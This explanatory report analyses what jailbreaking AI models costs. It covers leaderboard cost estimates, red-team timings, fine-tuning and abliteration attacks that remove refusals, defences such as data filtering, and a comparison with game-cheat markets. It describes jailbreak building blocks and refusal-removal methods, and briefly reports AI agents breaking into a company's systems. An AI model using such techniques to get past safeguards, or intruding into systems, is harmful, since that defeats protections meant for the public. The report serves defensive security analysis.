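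The times also varied within a single model. On one, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies thought this variation was why outsiders found the subject so confusing. A company can truthfully report that its model resists requests about biological weapons while somebody posts a toxic answer from the same model on social media.

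Davies saw little sign that models become hard to jailbreak simply by becoming clever enough to recognise what the user wants, as some researchers had expected. In a public contest that the institute ran with the safety company Gray Swan, models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions were only slightly harder to break. He credited stronger resistance mostly to targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra training. The gap between five hours and ten minutes is good evidence for his view, because the model was equally intelligent in both cases and only the effort spent protecting it differed.

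### A price in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), FAR.AI measured the cost of a much less skilled search. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are basic ways of presenting a harmful request, such as role-play, and the rest are optional additions, including disguised text, false claims of authority and follow-up messages. A program can combine them in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

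They tried all 1,500 attacks on four leading models in July 2026, with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, explosive, hacking, and radiological or nuclear. Testing every attack in full would have been too expensive, so they started with eight requests per domain and dropped an attack from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. If a remaining attack worked on at least half of 24 new requests, they tested it on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak in that domain if it worked on at least 54 of the 72.

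| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search | Estimated cost of finding one, median of five domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

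An attacker picking combinations at random would need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the combinations the expert chose, without adapting them to either model, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. The expert mostly hit the same weak points as the random search, so experience reduced the number of failed tries but did not uncover a different kind of weakness.

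The averages in the first cost column divide the cost of the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found, so they understate the cost to an attacker who needs only one. The estimates in the last column are for an attacker who tests one combination at a time, checks each promising one on about 100 requests, and stops at the first reliable one. They also account for near-duplicate jailbreaks. For hacking requests on Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives an average of $24, but the estimate for one reliable jailbreak is $206. FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap between the weakest and strongest models uses the averages. With the estimates, the gap is at least 87-fold.

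Both sets of figures leave out the attacker's time and any accounts the developer bans. They also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues accept that for an attacker without it, the dollar figures show only which models are harder to break. Using different assumptions changed the amounts a good deal but never changed the order of the models.

The number of jailbreaks is probably an undercount, because Timm and colleagues used automated judges, which missed 23.6% of the successes that people confirmed in a sample of 600 answers. If that rate held throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the cut-off.

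Grok and Gemini were weak in every domain except biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version of Grok, 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as its predecessor or more so. This fits Davies's explanation, since a general gain in the model's intelligence would be unlikely to have protected only biology.

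### What no successes in 1,000 tries implies

Timm and colleagues' result gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 combinations work as universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5, and the same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.3%.

If the success rate is at the upper limit of 0.3%, 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations could work on Fable 5, and a search of this size might still find none. An attacker would then need 333 tries on average, which is the basis for FAR.AI's figure of $14,200. That figure is an estimated minimum for the average cost of such a search, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If no combination works, the search would fail however much the attacker spent.

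The calculation also covers only attacks built from these 67 parts. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts the attack based on the model's responses, because running such a search for each model and request would have cost too much. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said explicitly that this was not the hardest possible test. FAR.AI also called the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in its announcement.

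### Why the UK institute still got through

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, confirms that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to each round's findings, but the institute succeeded in every round up to the report's publication on 9 July, often within hours. Some of its jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. FAR.AI tested the same model the following week and found nothing.

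The most important difference is the kind of attack. The institute's experts could study a refusal and change their approach, while FAR.AI sent prompts fixed in advance. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that adaptive attacks defeated defences that stopped nearly all fixed ones. One of the adaptive methods that FAR.AI excluded, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, came from a team that included Davies.

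OpenAI also gave the institute access that no outsider gets. The institute could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that checks for harmful content, and it could see the classifiers' results as they came in. This feedback can save an attacker a lot of work by letting them defeat the layers one at a time. Ordinary attackers would probably have needed longer than the institute did, but they have more than a few hours, and keeping a defence secret helped only a little in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

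Timing may also explain some of the difference. By the time GPT-5.6 Sol came out, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, so FAR.AI faced a better-protected system. Timing is unlikely to be the main reason, because the institute expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

The same thing happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak with its fixed attacks, but The Decoder reported that the institute had developed one in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

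Six hours of an expert's time at an assumed $200 an hour would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 for the same class of model. That limit is the price of one unskilled method, so a skilled attacker may pay much less. But the $1,200 doesn't cover the years the expert spent learning the work, and few criminals could hire someone from the institute's team.

These results don't continue the steep rise that Davies described. He reported more than seven hours in 2025, and the published figures for 2026 are six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be because the later figures are for hacking, while developers had worked longest on biology. The institute's team has also had more practice, so safeguards may have improved even if breaking them takes about as long as before. Davies said his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks each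 time defenders made progress.

OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. It worries less about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and each might need its own jailbreak. This is a sensible reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't make the ones the institute found less worrying, because they kept working through long tasks.

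### One attempt and fifty

For the newest models, the best public figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It measures how often one jailbreak attempt, whether a single message or a longer conversation, gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Three of the models came out in mid-November, and the table adds what their rates would imply for repeated attempts if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

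| Model and subject | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 21% | 69% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 29% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

The figure of 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰. Even if the model avoids giving a harmful answer 98.6% of the time, an attacker who tries 50 times has about an even chance of getting one. A program can make 50 attempts in a few minutes.

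Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose one attacker in ten knows a technique that works 14% of the time, and nothing the others try works. The average success rate is still 1.4% per attempt, but after 50 attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers will have succeeded. Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. iAfrica noted in a report on the tracker's launch that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

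Gray Swan's November contest suggests that skill matters a lot. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If every message had that chance of success, someone who sent 50 would have a 76% chance of at least one break. Participants sent well over 1,000 messages on average, yet only 26% of them ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which is hard to explain by luck.

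The models differed as much as the people did. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of messages succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. If messages were independent, an attacker would need about 231 of them for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and six for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

A developer can make the larger number much harder to reach by banning accounts. Getting one harmful answer is a much smaller feat than finding a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan counts single breaks, so its rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's.

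### Whether stronger AI helps attackers or defenders

A more capable model may recognise a trick that would fool a weaker one, but attackers can also use a more capable model to invent tricks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having models attack one another. They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, so that the models would agree to act as attackers. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human jailbreakers, including Crescendo. Each had up to 25 tries at 50 harmful requests. The study covered more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 target models that included several from OpenAI and Google.

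Better attackers succeeded more often, and better targets resisted more often. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice examination in many subjects. They found that success depended on the gap between the two scores:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73 × [ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))] − 0.79

Here s is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds, a is the attacker's score and t is the target's. If the scores are equal, the bracketed term is zero and s is 31%. To predict how well human attackers would do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%.

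| Target's score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

On this forecast, people will get steadily worse at jailbreaking models as the models become more capable than they are, and developers will have to rely on automated red teams. By the same formula, a company's model becomes easier to jailbreak as attackers' models improve, even if the company changes nothing. If the company's model scores 70%, an attacker's model that scores 50% would succeed on 9% of requests, one that scores 70% on 31%, and one that scores 85% on 68%.

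If attackers and targets improve together, the formula gives the same success rate as before. Stronger AI then helps whichever side has the better model. For a hosted service, this is usually the developer, which has its newest model before anyone else and can use it to attack its own safeguards. A business that builds a product on one model and doesn't update it for two years is much worse off.

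The forecast for human red teams has several limits. Panfilov and colleagues attacked models without the classifiers and bans that commercial services use, and they used an exam score to represent a person's ability. They acknowledge that their four methods do not fully capture how people keep learning and carry a trick from one harmful request to another. People can also use AI tools, so a human attacker's ability may not stay fixed while models improve. The UK institute's results from 2026 show that experts given a few hours could still break a leading model.

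Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues think intensive safety training was the reason, and they left these models out when fitting the curve for human attackers. The Llama 2 models among them were also known for refusing harmless requests, so some of that resistance made the models less useful to legitimate users.

Davies's contest found a much weaker link between capability and resistance than Panfilov and colleagues did. One likely reason is that Panfilov's group compared very different models, from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. A model that can barely follow a conversation is easy to fool, so a large gain in capability noticeably improves resistance. Among leading models with similar abilities, the developer's investment in safeguards may matter more. The curve also cannot fully separate the effects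 of capability and safeguards, because newer models tend to be both more capable and better protected.

An attacking model's scores in subjects such as psychology predicted its success better than its scores in science and mathematics. Persuading a model may draw on some of the same abilities as understanding people, though the correlation doesn't prove it. If so, a developer that tests a new model only for dangerous technical knowledge could miss how good it is at jailbreaking other models.

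### Automated attack and defence

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, the same search would cost an outsider more than $700,000. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model completed 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed none.

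The zero applies only to that one jailbreak. Despite all the computing, the institute's experts still found others, often within hours, so automated search has not yet replaced skilled people. But it gives the developer some advantages an outside attacker lacks. OpenAI can run millions of attempts without risking a ban, look inside its own safeguards during the search, and fix what it finds before releasing the model.

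In August 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models by having them play against each other. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, and it can keep discovering new strategies as OpenAI gives it more computing power. Attackers could train something similar. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained by using it for training. But computing power also helps defenders while the model is answering. Timm and colleagues say models set to reason for longer are generally harder to jailbreak, since they have more time to detect that something is wrong.

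OpenAI's results for successive models show that a model's own resistance to jailbreaks depends on whether the developer works on the model or on the safeguards around it. Without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, because most of that year's improvement was in the classifiers and monitoring. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used new training techniques on the model itself. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement holds over longer tasks. The other safeguards may stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. These are the company's own tests, however, and attackers will look for techniques that the tests leave out.

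A successful jailbreak may be more valuable on a stronger model because the model loses less of its ability. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax", and it used to give defenders some protection. Claude Opus 4, for instance, became much less accurate when Cunningham and colleagues used tricks to evade its classifiers. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. OpenAI similarly found that, with blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the CyberGym tasks normally and 83.0% with the best jailbreak applied.

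## Open weights and the weakest available model

The prices in FAR.AI's tests apply to attackers who have to go through the developer's servers. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need to search for a jailbreak, because they can train the model to stop refusing. Davies reported large improvements in some hosted models but "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights.

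The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users and patch it. An attacker who has removed the refusals once can therefore use the resulting model indefinitely. If the removal costs $200 and the attacker uses the model for two years, access costs about 27 cents a day.

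### Training the refusals away

Undoing safety fine-tuning can take far fewer examples than the thousands or even millions that developers use to teach refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 also lost most of its refusals after training on 100 examples or fewer.

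Both models then complied with harmful instructions that were not in the training examples. This makes sense if safety fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge in place, because hostile training would only have to change its willingness to answer.

Qi and colleagues found that harmless training data, taken from popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened the refusals, though less. They suggested that the models were partly forgetting their safety training or that training for helpfulness conflicted with it. A company that adapts a model for use in schools could therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing.

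Newer open-weight models are also easy to alter. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 of them in nine ways, mostly by fine-tuning. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general exam by more than 10%. Without that limit, some of the altered models were useless; in one case, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

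Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. In a smaller trial, the larger model was no more resistant. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 after training on 64 examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. These scores show that the models would answer, but not that their answers would enable anyone to build a weapon.

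### Hosted fine-tuning services

Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private did not protect it. But the provider of such a service can intervene at several points where the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

A provider can inspect the training data, but this leads to another cycle of attack and patch. Qi and colleagues expected providers to screen for harmful examples, so they also wrote ten examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic but taught the model to put obedience first. Training on these removed the safeguards of both models they tested almost completely.

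The provider also controls the training, so it can mix safety examples into the customer's data and test and repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these defences work only where one company controls the fine-tuning, because someone training a downloaded model can leave them out.

Even a weak defence may be useful under these conditions. Hossain and colleagues tried a milder attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, which is closer to what a dishonest customer might get past a provider. A training step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it processes a batch of text. When they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 from the same starting score on a version of Llama 3. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defence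 they tuned kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers have tried to make refusals survive fine-tuning meant to remove them. One approach is to simulate such attacks during safety training and adjust the model to make them less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and presented it as the first to withstand its developers' own rigorous red-teaming.

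Outside tests have been much less favourable. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training steps, but when other researchers attack the defences, the best withstand only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues report this gap, citing an earlier version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 version lists 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open weights as limited.

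Hossain and colleagues' test of TAR also shows that resistance can make a model less capable. TAR lowered a Llama 3 model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, to about 0.76. But the protected model scored about 18% on the general exam before anyone attacked it, compared with 45% for the ordinary one, so an honest user would have little reason to choose the protected model. About eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

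An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined two simpler methods, prefilling and abliteration, which disables the part of the model's processing that produces refusals. Defences that leave the harmful knowledge in the model were vulnerable to these methods, even if they were designed to withstand fine-tuning. The researchers proposed also training models against abliteration, which reduced the success of both kinds of attack, but they warned that the underlying problem remained.

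Since the developer can't patch downloaded copies, a tamper-resistant model also has to withstand every training method that anyone invents after its release.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

An attacker should need much more work to train a model for harmful use if it never learned the dangerous subject, because the attacker then has to teach it that subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data.

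A program set aside every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all of these documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. In another, a classifier checked some of them and restored those it classified as safe. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text and found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

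The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on about 300 million word fragments of biology text. Existing defences added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, one of the defences used for comparison.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or $136 at an assumed $4 an hour each. They expect good training text to be the greater obstacle. The dataset they used for the attack came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They think collecting suitable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That would not stop a government laboratory, and it would stop most novices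 only until somebody shared the text or a retrained model online.

Their experiments also showed that the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if the researchers put it in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the passage can also read it without AI. This is a good reply if the passage is easy to understand, but a weaker one if the attacker has many technical papers and needs the model to explain how they fit together.

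Filtering also seems to work better at removing specific knowledge than at preventing general bad behaviour. A model can insult people without having read any particular document. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Hacking knowledge may also be hard to filter, because much of it is useful for ordinary programming.

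The evidence for filtering comes from small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured what their models knew with biology questions, a much less direct test of danger than observing someone try to build a weapon. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as the substitute and removed individual word fragments instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. The method worked better as models grew. For the largest models, it made learning medicine 7,000 times slower, measured in computing. This is encouraging because one might expect larger models to be better at inferring the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

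*DETER* (2026) combined filtering with pretraining that suppresses learning of the unwanted subject. The combination made the subject harder to relearn with less damage to other abilities than suppression alone. The subject was again medicine, and the largest model had about a billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether the result holds for dangerous knowledge in a leading model.

### Whether safeguards only send attackers elsewhere

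As long as some open-weight models lack such protection, attackers can avoid well-protected ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends greatly on the weakest model available. A company that strengthens its safeguards may then shift misuse to other models instead of preventing it.

The attacker's cost for a task is the lowest price among all the models capable of doing it:

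cost = min (price of getting past the safeguards + price of running the model)

Suppose it costs an attacker $15,000 to get help from the leading model, $200 from a hosted rival and $50 from an altered open-weight model. If all three can do the task, the attacker pays $50, and would still pay $50 if the leading developer made its safeguards ten times as expensive to defeat. If only the leading model can do it, the attacker pays $15,000. The leading developer's safeguards therefore matter only for tasks that less protected models can't do.

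Tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, suggest that switching would be easy for many hacking tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing exploits. AISI reported that safeguards hardly interfered with its own tests. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused but complied when testers repeated the request a few times.

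Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack on a company network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far through the attack as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did considerably worse.

Safeguards would still prevent some misuse even if attackers could switch to a less protected model. Trying one model after another takes time and gives companies more chances to notice, and FAR.AI thinks that some attackers will give up or settle for something less harmful. Running a large model privately also requires buying or renting expensive hardware. Using a company that hosts open-weight models is easier, but the company can monitor requests and ban accounts.

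FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences that some developers already use. If every hosted model met it, attackers could no longer save money by moving from one company to another. But nobody can apply the standard to downloaded copies of open-weight models, which limits how much it could achieve.

### What a few months' delay is worth

A more hopeful view is that safeguards on the leading closed models keep new abilities away from attackers until open-weight models catch up. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in general capability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

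Estimates of the lag vary with the date and the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's figures since 2025. CAISI's report lists the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, and the lags given here for GLM-5.2 are the differences between its release date and theirs.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
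| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate for a newer model was at the long end of that range. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, cautions that such comparisons use simple, standardised set-ups, without the programming tools that models learn to use in training.

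If a closed model can first do a dangerous task in January and an open-weight model matches it in May, good safeguards on the closed model can prevent four months of misuse. This assumes that every other closed model that can do the task before May is also well protected. If a poorly protected rival can do it in February, the safeguards prevent only one month of misuse. The delay is longer for attackers who have only a home computer, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched leading models within a year.

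A four-month lag can be very useful to defenders in computer security. AISI calls it a preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. If each new ability reaches attackers four months late, defenders keep this advantage.

But defenders benefit only if repairs reach users in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so the model could use each fix to find the flaw in the version people were still running. Since an attacker didn't need the leading model for this, stronger safeguards on closed models would not have helped, but faster updates would have.

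The four-month delay helps less against biological weapons because a vaccine, unlike a browser update, usually takes much longer than that to develop and distribute. The delay also matters less to an attacker who only has to reach a fixed level of ability once. Safeguards therefore mainly postpone such dangers, unless the developers of open-weight models keep the dangerous knowledge out of them or governments use the time to prepare.

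Safeguards on closed models are most useful after a large jump in ability. CAISI measured how far models got in building exploits for known flaws, with the closed models' outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, so an attacker restricted to GLM-5.2 would have had a much weaker tool. AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps, so the wait could be longer or shorter than four months.

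Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

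Once developers release a model's weights, they no longer have a real chance to limit its misuse. Before release, they could remove the model's refusals themselves and measure what it can then do, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers were testing this comprehensively. The Next Web reported in 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities did not yet cover open-weight models.

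## What cheating in online games shows about the contest

Game companies have spent more than 20 years defending software that runs on the attacker's computer, and developers of open-weight models now have to do the same. Cheats are also better documented than jailbreaks. Dozens of websites sell cheats openly and list which ones currently work, so researchers can measure what an attack costs and how often a defence interrupts it.

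### How cheats and anti-cheat systems work

In an online shooter, players try to shoot one another's characters. Each player's computer runs a copy of the game, and the company's server connects the copies. Each copy stores in memory the facts it needs to draw the scene, such as the other characters' positions. Most cheats are programs that read or change that memory. A wallhack shows the cheater opponents hidden behind walls, and an aimbot points the cheater's gun at opponents. Newer aimbots imitate human aiming, which makes them harder to spot.

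The simplest anti-cheat systems scan the player's computer. Valve, the company behind Counter-Strike, searches for the signatures of known cheats, much as a virus scanner does. This method misses a new cheat until somebody adds its signature to the list. Other systems check the game's files for changes, or scramble the game's code so that cheat makers take longer to understand it.

A cheat program can hide fairly easily from a scanner with the same or fewer privileges. Many companies therefore install an anti-cheat driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect every other program. Windows normally loads only drivers that Microsoft has signed. Cheat makers get around this by loading a signed driver with a known flaw and using the flaw to run their own code in the kernel. Vanguard, the anti-cheat software for the shooter Valorant, starts when the computer does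 so that cheats can't load before it.

Attackers can also go below the operating system. Karkallis and Blasco Alís (2025) used a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, to run cheats against three popular games from underneath Windows. *Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 conference talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia, described cheaters who plug in a card that reads the computer's memory directly. Anti-cheat systems look for such cards, so the cards' makers disguise them as harmless devices such as network cards.

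The cheater does not control the company's server. The server can recalculate the result of each move instead of trusting the player's computer, and it can withhold information. Riot Games, which makes Valorant, designed its server not to send an opponent's position while that opponent is behind a wall, so a wallhack, which reveals opponents through walls, has nothing to show. Withholding positions can't stop an aimbot, which aims for the player, because the player's computer needs a visible opponent's position to draw them.

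*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) reproduces ratings, based on one researcher's judgement, of how well defenses resist tampering on a scale from 1 to 4. Refusing to trust the player's computer scores 4, a kernel driver 3 and a list of known cheats 1. The most resistant approach scores only 2 for efficiency, because it gives the server more work and may slow the game down.

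A company that detects a cheat usually bans the account, but not always immediately. According to *Goals and methodology*, an unofficial copy of Valve's documentation for game developers, bans take effect a few days after detection so that cheat makers can't easily tell what was detected. Suppose a cheat has 16 components and the scanner recognises one of them. With instant bans, the cheat's maker could identify that component in four tests, switching off half of the remaining candidates each time. If each ban takes five days to arrive, the same search takes 20 days. The maker could test several versions at once, but would lose more accounts. Valve also refuses to tell banned players which program it detected, according to its support page *I've been VAC banned*.

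### What cheats cost

*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed public study of the market for cheats, examined 80 websites that sell them, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sites work like ordinary online shops, with customer reviews and card payments. Subscriptions cost $10 to $240 a month according to the paper, and about $12 to $220 according to a later talk.

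The researchers had no sales figures, so they estimated revenue from each site's visits:

monthly revenue = average monthly price × monthly visits × share of visits that lead to a sale

The revenue estimates assume that 0.7% to 4% of visits end in a purchase, the range for general online retail. A site called Sky Cheats had about 197,000 visits a month and an average price of $92, which gives monthly revenue of between $128,000 and $730,000. For all 80 sites together, the estimate is $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month.

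These totals are rough, and they leave out Asian sites, forums and free cheats. In one check, made possible by a lawsuit, payment records showed that a site had sold 5,848 cheats for one game in 19 months, 58% more than the method's highest estimate. Intorqa, a game security firm, put worldwide cheat subscriptions at $3.5 billion, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026). That is nearly 50 times the top of the university estimate. The gap seems too large for the missing markets to explain, and Intorqa sells protection against cheats.

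Lawsuits have done little to shrink the market for cheats. Selling them is legal in most countries, though not in China or South Korea. Bungie, a game company, won $6.7 million in damages from one seller for copyright infringement, but all the sites it had sued were still in business when Collins and colleagues wrote their paper.

The researchers ran 14 harmless tests against 11 popular shooters to compare their defences. They tried, for example, to alter game files, inject code and load an unsigned driver, and recorded whether the anti-cheat system blocked the attempt, crashed the game or banned the account. They ranked the games' defences and compared the ranking with the average price of each game's cheats on 21 sites.

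The correlation between the strength of a game's defence and the price of cheats for it was 0.948, where 1 would mean the two rose together in a straight line. The number of players a game had was almost unrelated to the price. Collins and colleagues infer that a stronger defence makes cheats more expensive to develop, and that sellers pass on the cost.

This is good evidence that a defence can raise attackers' costs without keeping every attacker out, since every game in the study had cheats for sale. But 11 games are a small sample. The correlation also uses average prices, because prices varied so much between sites. One site, Veteran Cheats, charged from $22 to $254 depending on the game. The tests covered only defences on the player's computer, so a game with good checks on its server could rank too low.

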